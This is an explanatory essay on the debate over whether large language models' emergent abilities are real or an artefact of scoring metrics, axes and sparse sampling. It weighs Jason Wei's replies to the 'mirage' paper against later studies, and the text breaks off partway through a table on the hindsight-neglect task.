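# Jason Wei's defense of emergent abilities against the mirage critique

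## What are emergent abilities, and why were they called a mirage?

An emergent ability of a large language model is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Jason Wei, then a researcher at Google, and fifteen co-authors popularized the idea in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022). They collected dozens of tasks on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and much better after that. In April 2023, three Stanford computer scientists disputed the finding in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). They argued that models improve steadily and that the scoring rules make this look like a sudden jump. Wei replied the next month in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that for many tasks a strict scoring rule measures what people want.

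Some of the interest in the dispute comes from AI safety. If abilities can appear without warning as models grow, dangerous abilities can too. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this worry in their introduction.

### Tokens, scale and loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 models, puts the average at about 0.7 words per token.

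Researchers measure a model's scale by its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or by the computation used to train it, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). GPT-3 came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and training took from about 2×10^20 FLOPs for the smallest to 3×10^23 for the largest. The two measures mostly rise together, so a graph looks much the same plotted against either one.

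Cross-entropy loss measures how well a language model predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.9 gives 0.11, and 1 gives zero, so lower is better. Averaged over a lot of text, the loss falls with scale so regularly that a simple formula, called a scaling law, fits it. Wei and colleagues point to curves that hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can fit the formula to the losses of small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one before training it.

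Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in ...". They say this means nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a graph, the score stays near chance until the models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance. They do not claim that this threshold is fixed for a given ability. On 14 tasks, for instance, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

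The standard example is arithmetic. Brown and colleagues showed each GPT-3 model a few solved problems, then asked it 2,000 random questions of each kind (556 plus 497, say) and counted only exactly correct answers. The largest model got 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got less than 10% of either. Wei and colleagues plotted results from a similar test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 stays close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation. It first rises above chance at 13 billion parameters, or about 2×10^22 FLOPs, and most of its improvement comes at larger scales. LaMDA, a Google model family, rises above chance only at 68 billion parameters.

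Arithmetic was one of many abilities called emergent. Wei's 2022 blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 tasks from BIG-Bench, 51 subjects from MMLU, seven single tasks, and twelve prompting methods that help only large models. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers from many institutions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering fields from law to physics. Two researchers who worked on the 2022 paper labeled the BIG-Bench tasks by judgment, going through 210 of them together and agreeing on which ones showed performance that stayed near chance and then rose sharply.

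### How a smooth curve can look like a jump

Rylan Schaeffer, then a second-year graduate student, began to doubt these claims during a lecture on emergent abilities. According to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), he noticed that many of the examples appeared under a few specific scoring methods. He wrote a paper with Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo challenging two properties of emergent abilities, sharpness and unpredictability. Wei's one-sentence definition doesn't mention sharpness, but the accompanying graphs show it clearly.

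Their explanation starts from a scaling law. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the chance p that the model gets a single token right is

p = exp(−loss(N))

and this rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose the answer to a question is L tokens long and the researcher scores it by exact match, which gives 1 if the whole answer equals the target and 0 otherwise. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of scoring 1 is about p^L. A gentler rule is token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the target. Its expected value is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

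For example, an answer might be five tokens long, and four models of increasing size might get each token right with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Chance p of a correct token | Loss per token | Exact match, p^5 | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.002 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.031 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.168 | 1.5 | almost none |
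| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.590 | 0.5 | almost none |

Each step up in p removes exactly one wrong token, while exact match on the same answers rises by 0.03, then 0.14, then 0.42. Someone who saw only the exact-match column would think very little happened until the last model or two.

The final column shows a second effect, which Schaeffer and colleagues call resolution. The smallest nonzero score on a 100-question test is 1%. The model with p = 0.3 gets about one answer in 400 right, so it would score zero on 78% of such tests, and a researcher would record the ability as absent. With 2,000 questions, the same model would average about five correct answers. A third effect is sparse sampling. If a developer trains only one or two very large models, the graph has no points in the range where the score climbs.

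Under the power law, the exact-match curve for five tokens is the single-token curve shifted to the right by a fixed factor of scale. On a logarithmic scale axis, which these graphs usually use, the two curves have the same shape. So in this model, a longer answer delays success without making it more sudden, and much of the apparent jump depends on how many of the tested models fall on the flat part of the curve before it rises.

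Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is not true, and that they keep it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The assumption can greatly change the predicted score. If a model's errors cluster, so that it tends to get all five tokens right or all five wrong, exact match stays close to p, and the model with p = 0.3 would score nearly 0.3 instead of 0.002. Real answers presumably fall somewhere in between. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, which can make one digit wrong and leave the others correct. The appendix to the mirage paper also assumes that every token is equally hard, which Schaeffer and colleagues call empirically false, and one step uses an approximation that "would make most mathematicians cry".

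The mirage argument requires the loss to fall smoothly and predictably, but not to follow an exact power law. Slides from a Stanford seminar, the ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), make the same point and add that edit distance does not change linearly with the logarithm of model size either, though its curve is often smoother.

Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation because the answer may be a single letter, which leaves no string of token probabilities to multiply. Multiple-choice accuracy is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, if the probability on the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, accuracy jumps from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here can be computed as the squared difference between that probability and 1, barely changes, from (1 − 0.49)² = 0.26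 to (1 − 0.51)² = 0.24. But for accuracy on a whole test to jump, many questions have to make this switch at about the same scale, and the simple model doesn't explain why they would.

### Three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first returned to arithmetic, testing the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits, but when the same answers were scored by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. They then generated more test questions and found that all four models scored above chance even under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L implies.

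This is good evidence that the small models had some ability on these tasks, but weaker evidence about the shape of the curve. Almost any four rising scores look fairly smooth. The largest model is also 26 times the size of the next one, and the four did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where Wei and his co-authors placed the start of the jump.

The authors used published BIG-Bench results for model families they could not query. They applied an existing emergence score, which divides the gap between a family's best and worst results by the typical change in results from one model size to the next. Results of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give a score of 4, while results of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.54 give 53. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed possible emergence. Because the score can only suggest a jump, they also checked the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei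 had labelled by hand. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in those tasks appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match.

The 92% looks largely like a result of how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) prepared the BIG-Bench records for a different study, *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* At one point they kept only the records whose preferred metric was exact match, multiple-choice accuracy or ROUGE-L-Sum (described below), which left 93% of the records they had. If jumps fell on tasks at random, about 93% of them would turn up under those three metrics. The comparison is rough, since it involves three metrics instead of two and counts records (one model on one task with a given number of examples) instead of tasks. The lack of emergence under the other 34 metrics also seems largely to reflect how BIG-Bench uses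 them, since many have names, such as "gender_minority_bias_score", that suggest they serve only a task or two.

Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and the jumps do not show up under the other metrics. BIG-Bench also includes the outputs of the LaMDA models, so they picked tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice accuracy and rescored those outputs with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. This check is stronger evidence because it changes only the scoring and keeps the tasks and models fixed.

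Two other BIG-Bench metrics come up often in this dispute, and both give partial credit. BLEU counts the short runs of words that an answer shares with a reference text. ROUGE-L-Sum measures the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order, even if other words come between them, and can combine matches from several references. But BLEU multiplies the match rates for runs of one to four words, so a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no run of four. In simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo for the later conference version of their paper, both scores dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. A jump in BLEU therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's ability jumped. Wei and colleagues had already considered the choice of metric in 2022 and judged it an incomplete explanation, partly because performance on some tasks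 also jumped under partial-credit metrics.

In the last test, the researchers tried to produce abrupt new abilities in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks called autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, on a standard set of photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they instead counted the images whose error fell below a cutoff, the ability to rebuild images appeared abruptly for some cutoffs. Networks that classify handwritten digits and characters showed similar jumps when they got credit only if every image in a group was classified correctly. These experiments prove that the choice of metric can make smooth progress look like a jump. Only the GPT-3 and LaMDA rescoring bears on whether this happened for any particular language task.

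### What the authors did not claim

The paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. Even in the May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. They were disputing the examples already published. They also noted that they could not rescore many of those examples because models such as PaLM and Gopher were private.

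Schaeffer and colleagues made the paper's wording more cautious for NeurIPS 2023, the machine learning conference where it won an outstanding paper award (AIhub, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, 2024). In the preprint, they ended the caption of Figure 2, which lays out their model, by concluding that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's choice of metrics". In the conference version, they wrote that the observation of such abilities "can be explained by" that choice and does not require fundamental changes in the models, but they kept the stronger claim in the caption's bold heading. Elsewhere, they changed their description of metric choice from "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities to "possibly responsible for some" of them.

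The conference version also allows for a rival explanation, in which the scaling law itself has a break and some abilities really do appear abruptly. The authors say both explanations could be true, each for different abilities. They add that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combination was likely to show a jump by chance. They put the number of combinations at around a million, and although their own figures multiply to only about 88,000, the concern still holds.

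Schaeffer went further in public. He told Stanford HAI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, and said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The second claim is about forecasting, but none of the three tests was a forecast. Schaeffer and his coauthors rescored existing models and did not use small models to predict a larger model's score before seeing it.

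## Is the jump only a product of how results are scored and plotted?

Wei addresses the objections to emergent abilities one at a time. He starts with the scoring rule, which he discusses at greatest length, then turns to the axes of the graphs and the gaps between model sizes.

### Exact match and the sum 15 + 23

Wei accepts that some abilities that jump under exact match improve smoothly under a softer score, but he thinks the jump still matters, because for many tasks exact match is what people want. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. Wei thinks that giving 37 more credit than −2.591 because it is closer doesn't help test whether a model can add, and that any rule for assigning partial credit would be arbitrary. He also calls benchmarks an "optimization function" for researchers. Researchers work to raise whatever number a benchmark reports, so he thinks it should be the number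 that matters.

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* uses almost the same example to explain the Stanford group's opposite view, that 376 seems a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34 does.

Token edit distance, the score the group used for arithmetic, doesn't measure closeness in that sense. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has one digit wrong but is off by 7,000, while 399 is one less than 400 but differs from it in every digit. So Wei has a point about arbitrary credit if the credit is meant to show how good an answer is. But edit distance counts wrong tokens, so it is a reasonable gauge of how well the model predicts text.

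Some critics also complain that the softer scores were chosen after the fact. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on the mirage paper pointed out that researchers had picked accuracy before anyone knew how it would change with scale, while Schaeffer and colleagues picked edit distance to explain away jumps already observed. Another replied that partial credit is a natural idea, and that people mostly leave it out when marking students because it takes more effort. The complaint fits edit distance better than the Brier score, which BIG-Bench already offered.

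### Three claims in one word

People who say that an ability "jumps" may mean that the model itself changes abruptly as it grows, that its usefulness changes abruptly, or that nobody could have used smaller models to predict the change. Any of these can be true without the others.

Wei's argument about 15 + 23 supports only the claim about usefulness. That people want the answer 38 doesn't show how the model changes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, or whether a developer could have forecast the result. Schaeffer and colleagues focus on sharpness and unpredictability, so they mainly dispute the other two claims. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets them similarly, as allowing all-or-nothing scores but arguing that behavior which becomes predictable under another score was never emergent in the sense of being unpredictable. Wei is therefore largely defending a claim about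 usefulness that his critics had not attacked.

Whether a jump can be predicted matters for safety. A LessWrong commenter compared a forecast that language models will suddenly become competent at hacking into computers at 10^28 FLOPs of training with a forecast that they will do so at some level nobody can name in advance. The models' usefulness to a hacker changes just as abruptly in both cases, but the commenter was far more worried by the second. That is reasonable, since a known threshold gives people time to prepare.

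The computer scientist Boaz Barak has an analogy for this in *Emergent abilities and grokking*. An athlete is learning to jump over a one-meter hurdle. The height of the jumps rises continuously with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Suppose that the jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimeters. At an average of 85 centimeters the athlete clears the hurdle about once in 700 attempts. At 95 it is 16% of attempts, at 105 it is 84%, and at 110 it is 98%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the same idea in a formula. A model of scale s has a continuous hidden score Z_s, the task has a threshold τ, and the benchmark reports

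A_s = P(Z_s > τ)

Measuring the height of an athlete's jumps lets a coach estimate when the athlete will start to clear a hurdle, while recording only whether each jump succeeded shows almost no progress for a long time.

Barak doesn't conclude that all emergent abilities are mirages. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get a series of steps right, and one mistake can lead to errors in everything after it. With 100 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. He adds that people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before they have solved it. A developer might therefore predict a model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it will solve with ten times the computation.

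This gives Wei's side a reason, missing from the 15 + 23 example, why all-or-nothing tasks might also be hard to forecast. Unlike the coach, a developer often doesn't know how high the hurdle is. But assuming that every step must succeed the first time is too strict for a model that can check its work. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%.

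A smooth cause can also have an abrupt effect that no scoring rule created. The slides from the ReFORM Reading Group mention cliques in random graphs, which are groups of points in which every point connects to every other. If each pair of points is connected with a certain probability, then as that probability rises, the chance of finding a clique of a given size can go from almost zero to almost one within a narrow range. The slides also question whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probabilities.

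### When is a nearly correct answer worth something?

Wei limits his claim to "many tasks", and how many depends largely on how hard it is to find and fix a mistake. Someone who is told that 15 + 23 is 37 has to redo the sum to discover the error, so the answer saves no work. A password with one wrong character doesn't work at all. But a decent draft of a letter may save most of the effort of writing it, and a program with one bug can be nearly as useful as a correct one if a test points to the faulty line. For tasks like the last two, partial credit measures usefulness better than exact match does.

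The same goes for dangerous abilities. One LessWrong commenter suggested that an AI able to complete 90% of a pathogen's design might be harmless, while one that could complete all of it would be deadly. But the less capable AI would already be dangerous in the hands of an expert who could supply the missing 10%.

Exact match can also be a poor guide to usefulness on tasks where only a perfect answer will do. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, though that model got fewer than one in ten of these problems right and still couldn't add by the standard of the 15 + 23 example. The graphs of emergent abilities mark where a model rises above chance, not where it becomes reliable enough to use.

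A model may become useful much earlier on tasks where a computer can easily check the answers. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. It would look nearly useless on a graph of single-attempt accuracy, but it has a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts, and a user with an automatic checker can discard the failures.

A model's usefulness can change abruptly, but it doesn't always, and the change may not come at the scale where exact match starts to climb. Wei's point about optimization is sound, since researchers who tuned a model to edit distance might reward wrong sums that look right. But that isn't a reason to report only exact match, because researchers can score the same outputs both ways, using exact match as the goal and edit distance to watch for early progress.

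### Logarithmic axes

Some people blamed the jump on the graph's logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step multiplies the model's size by the same factor. They argued that the curve would look smooth on a linear axis. Wei redrew the arithmetic graph with a linear axis and still found the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters, though the graph was harder to read. He also defends the logarithmic axis because developers scale models by multiplying their size. PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each about eight times the last, and each LaMDA model was roughly twice the size of the one before.

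Wei is right about this, and the objection is weak. Stretching the horizontal axis changes how steep a curve looks, but a model that scored zero still scores zero. On a linear axis that runs to 175 billion parameters, every model up to 13 billion sits in the leftmost 8%, so early progress would be no easier to see.

The vertical axis matters more. Wei considers the objection that the 2022 paper implicitly expects a straight line when scale is plotted logarithmically and score linearly, though an exponential or some other curve might fit. He agrees that it makes sense to try a logarithmic vertical axis too, but plots error rate instead of accuracy, because accuracy is often zero and zero has no logarithm. He reports that the curve keeps the same shape.

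That test was almost certain to come out as it did. In the five-token example from the previous section, the two smallest models had exact-match accuracies of 0.002 and 0.031. Their error rates are 0.998 and 0.969, which look alike on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. On a logarithmic axis where each factor of ten takes up one centimeter, the two error rates are about a tenth of a millimeter apart. The accuracies are 11 millimeters apart on the same scale, because the larger model is right about 13 times as often. A logarithmic error axis helps distinguish 99% from 99.9% accuracy on tasks that models have nearly mastered, but it hides early progress on tasks they still almost always fail.

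If the simple model behind the mirage argument held exactly, the right choice of axes would remove the jump. Exact match would be p^L, so its negative logarithm would be L times the loss per token. For the four models in the example, this falls from 6.0 to 3.5, 1.8 and 0.5. Because the loss follows a power law, the flat stretch and the jump would lie on the same straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

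Drawing that line requires enough test data to measure the small models' accuracy, so Wei's zeros are a real obstacle. A model that gets one answer in 400 right needs about 4,500 questions to produce 11 correct answers, and even that estimate could be off by roughly 30% either way. If each token has only a 10% chance of being right, the model gets one five-token answer in 100,000 right. A computer can generate that many arithmetic problems, as Schaeffer and colleagues did on a smaller scale for their retest, but exam questions written by people are much scarcer. Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. The test needs about 7,500 questions for a rise to 26% to be twice the statistical error.

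Berti and colleagues object to the logarithmic accuracy axis in the graph of that retest, which they argue can create an illusion of smoothness. On some of the longer answers, accuracy rose from under 10% in models with one to ten billion parameters to nearly 100% in the largest, and they ask whether that isn't a significant jump. It is certainly a significant jump in usefulness, and a linear axis shows it best. A logarithmic axis better shows whether small models were already improving. Neither graph is wrong, but a researcher who shows only one will tend to favor one side of the dispute.

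### Gaps between model sizes

The last objection is that the graphs have too few points. Adding one parameter to a model with 1,000,000 seems unlikely to raise its score from 50%, which is chance on a two-option test, to 90%. If developers trained models at enough intermediate sizes, the improvement would surely look continuous. GPT-3's two largest models differ in size by a factor of 13, and many curves, gentle or steep, could connect their arithmetic scores.

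Wei calls this reasonable in theory, but says developers don't have such a fine series of models in practice. Even if they did, he argues, performance would still be flat below some threshold and rise above it, and nobody could predict the rise from the flat part. He contrasts this with GPT-4's loss on some evaluations, which OpenAI could predict from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. He writes that other behaviors are unpredictable even from models trained with half the computation. He gives no source for that figure, although the arithmetic spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters is consistent with it.

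This reply drops the claim that the model changes abruptly and relies only on unpredictability. It is stronger than the 15 + 23 argument because it addresses a point the critics dispute. But it depends on the flat part of the curve being truly flat. It wasn't flat in the arithmetic retest, where all four GPT-3 models scored above chance once the test had enough questions. On tasks that nobody has retested this way, a flat line may mean either that the small models lack the ability or that the test had too few questions to detect it.

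Wei also mentions a weakness in the 2022 definition. A model with one or two parameters performs at random on almost everything, so nearly any ability is absent from some smaller model, and "not present in smaller models" rules out very little without a size threshold. The researcher Tal Linzen suggested to Wei that the definition should specify one. Wei treats this as a quibble that few people make.

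A denser series might not look smooth either if developers trained each size only once. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that otherwise identical training runs can fall into separate clusters of success and failure. According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, varying the random starting point. Near the size where the ability appeared, some models learned the task and others failed, while the chance of success rose smoothly with size. A graph with one run per size could therefore show a sudden jump or a gentle slope, depending on luck. Training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive.

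### How the critics responded

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo seem never to have answered Wei's post directly. The conference version of their paper cites his 2022 paper and his list of 137 abilities, but not the post. In a concession missing from the May 2023 preprint, they write that the best metric "arguably depends on human preferences" and that they know of no studies measuring whether human judgment itself has a threshold. They also advise researchers who prefer all-or-nothing scores to collect a lot of test data, and say that continuous scores are probably better for forecasting.

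Miranda came closest to a reply in his interview with AIhub, though he didn't mention Wei. He said a high-school student who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, because people don't conclude from one mistake that a person can't do math. He suggested that researchers look for metrics that are close to what they want but less prone to sharp jumps. Partial credit is useful to a teacher, who wants to know what the student has learned and is likely to manage next, but it is less useful to a customer who gets the wrong change.

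Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said.

Schaeffer himself had become more cautious by September 2024. In the podcast episode *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (Imbue, 2024), he said that "the jury is definitely still out" and that maybe models can have emergent abilities after all. He now said the paper's main lesson was that anyone predicting what a model will be able to do should consider together how the model improves, which metric will score it and how much test data there is.

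## Do some abilities still jump when partial credit is given?

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic and a few multiple-choice tasks, the jumps disappeared. Wei accepts this for some tasks but says it doesn't follow for all of them, and he gives examples of abilities that jump even when partly correct answers earn credit. If those examples are correct, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain every jump.

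### Loss on six tasks

Most of his evidence comes from Appendix A of the 2022 paper. Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-Bench tasks that looked emergent in the LaMDA models. Three require a written answer: modified arithmetic, unscrambling words, and turning text in the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. The other three are multiple-choice. On all six, models with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to chance.

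The researchers then plotted the cross-entropy loss on the same six tasks to check whether the small models were improving even though their usual scores stayed flat. The loss fell on all six, so they were improving, as the critics' explanation predicts.

On the three written-answer tasks, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the scale where the ordinary score began to rise sharply. For modified arithmetic, Wei writes that the loss is only slightly smoother than the score. For transliteration, he points to "a large kink" that breaks the trend and is hard to predict.

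A kink like that, where the loss falls slowly and then quickly, is a problem for the simple version of the mirage argument. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in scale multiplies the loss by the same factor, so a loss of 4 might fall to 3.2, then 2.56, then 2.05, with each drop smaller than the last. The kink doesn't fit that pattern, and exact match can't be the cause because it isn't used to calculate the loss. The evidence for the steep part of the curve is thin, though, because the paper mentions only two LaMDA sizes above 27 billion parameters, 68 and 137 billion.

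The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence for the critics than they seem. Among the small models, loss fell for correct and incorrect options alike, which Wei and colleagues attribute to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. Suppose one model puts 97% on a random option out of four and 1% on each of the others, for an average loss of 3.46, while a second puts 25% on every option, for a loss of 1.39. Both are right a quarter of the time, which is no better than chance, so the second model's lower loss doesn't reflect any knowledge of the questions. In Appendix A, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers separated only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose at the same point.

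### BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT

Wei and colleagues also plotted three written-answer tasks under every score that BIG-Bench supplied, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a text against a reference. All three tasks jumped under every score. Berti and colleagues name four tasks that jump under partial credit: transliteration, modified arithmetic, French-English translation and periodic elements (naming a chemical element from its atomic number).

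Partial credit doesn't guarantee a score that rises evenly with the share of correct tokens, however. Suppose a model gets each word of a transliteration right with probability w, independently of the others. Runs of one, two, three and four words then match with probabilities w, w², w³ and w⁴. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these, which is w^2.5, if one ignores its penalty for short answers. If each word is two tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, then w = p² and

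BLEU ≈ p^5

This is the exact-match formula for a five-token answer, so BLEU would jump just as exact match does, even though p improves smoothly.

ROUGE-L-Sum also rose sharply in the mirage paper's simulations. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the way it combines matches from several reference texts, which helps accurate models most. That explanation is weaker for a task with one right answer, such as naming an element. With a single reference, the score is close to the share of words the model gets right in order, although every token in a word still has to be correct.

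The mirage paper never tests these examples directly. It reprints a published curve for the periodic elements task, but only to compare it with one of the image experiments. It does not rescore transliteration, although LaMDA's outputs were available. Transliteration remains Wei's best example from the appendix, mainly because of the kink in its loss curve.

### How total loss can hide a jump

In an undated blog post, *Some intuitions about large language models*, Wei explains how a model's total loss can fall smoothly with scale while the loss curve for one task bends. He treats the total loss as a weighted average over the huge number of tasks involved in predicting text, such as grammar, sentiment and arithmetic. When the total falls from 4 to 3, those tasks needn't all improve equally. Grammar may have been perfect already, while math improves a lot.

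For example, if arithmetic makes up one token in 10,000 and its loss suddenly drops from 3 to 0.5, the total loss falls by only 0.00025, which is too small to see on a scaling curve.

This is a good reply to the step in the mirage argument that applies a regularity found in general text to the tokens of a particular task. But it shows only that a sudden improvement is possible, because the total could look equally smooth whether thousands of skills jump at different scales or none do.

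An experiment described by Berti and colleagues is strong evidence that a smooth metric doesn't always remove a jump. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into a large collection of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, models memorized almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Memorization also showed a sharp transition as model size increased. Both transitions remained when the researchers measured validation loss, which is continuous. They attribute the transitions to a model's limited capacity, which training divides between the two sources. The experiment tested memorization of invented biographies, though, which is very different from learning to reason.

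### A threshold in training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the mirage argument on ordinary exam questions. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. Models with the same training loss scored about the same on these benchmarks, whatever their size.

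On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of grade-school math problems). On these, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability on the correct option and the Brier score. The probability began to improve at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score was improving before that threshold, but they argue that this wasn't progress on the task. A model that ignores the question has a Brier score, summed over four options, of 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on A, but 0.75 if it always puts 25% on each option. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as better than guessing, and their models' scores first did so at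 the threshold.

They apply the same reasoning to the four tasks in the mirage paper's Brier-score graph. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. If so, the smooth curves partly show models becoming less overconfident, and the mirage paper's best evidence from multiple-choice tasks is weaker than it looks.

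Too little test data can't easily explain the flat part of the MMLU curve. With 14,042 questions, the statistical error on a score of 25% is less than half a percentage point. The answer format is a more plausible explanation, since small models may know some answers but fail to match them to the letters A to D. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

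This supports Wei's claim that some abilities are absent at first and appear later, even under continuous scores. It gives less support to the idea of a leap, since scores climbed gradually after the threshold. It also makes model size less important, because a smaller model can reach the same loss with more training. The researchers used continuous scores on only two benchmarks, both multiple-choice exams. They scored GSM8K by exact match alone, so the mirage explanation could still apply there. The loss threshold of 2.2 is specific to their training text and tokens.

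### Same size, different luck

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, as the previous section described, small models that differed only in their random starting point split into those that learned to count or add and those that didn't. To check whether exact-match scoring had created the split, the researchers gave each answer a continuous score, the highest loss on any of its tokens. The addition models still fell into two groups.

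The researchers also found two groups of runs under ordinary average loss, which addresses a possible objection that scoring by the worst token alone is too harsh. They used Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer of the 500-million-parameter model with random values, then retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, one group scored near zero and another scored 25% or above. Above 20%, all the runs reached about the level of guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level consistently when MMLU made up 10% of the mixture.

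The result supports Wei on one important point, that trained models can either have an ability or lack it, with few in between, even when the score is continuous. The addition task also had a real minimum size, with successful runs appearing abruptly once the networks had three layers. But most runs succeeded only at a much larger size, so a jump on a graph may not mark the smallest model that could have learned the task.

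What this means for the jumps of 2022 is less clear. The addition and counting models are tiny, and the Qwen models were relearning something the researchers had damaged. Guessing on MMLU would earn 25%, so a model that scores near zero isn't giving valid answers, and the split was largely in whether models followed the answer format. None of this shows whether training GPT-3 a hundred separate times would have produced some models that could add and others that couldn't.

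Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them. This counts against a universal threshold in model size, but it doesn't rule out jumps within a single model family. Families with different training data would jump at different sizes, so the average would look gradual.

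### Hindsight neglect

Wei ends his post with two examples, one of which is hindsight neglect. Performance on this task gets worse across several increases in model size and then rises sharply. He doubts that changing the metric or the graph would make this look smooth or predictable.

The task comes from a contest, described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking. It first sees solved examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, but the final question breaks the pattern. For instance, someone takes a bet with a 10% chance of winning $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100, and wins. The bet loses $85 on average, so the right answer is that it wasn't worth taking.

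Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested four PaLM models on the task, where guessing would score 50%. They also tried adding another solved example to the prompt, with and without the reasoning written out.

| PaLM parameters | Original prompt | Extra example, no reasoning | Extra example with reasoning |
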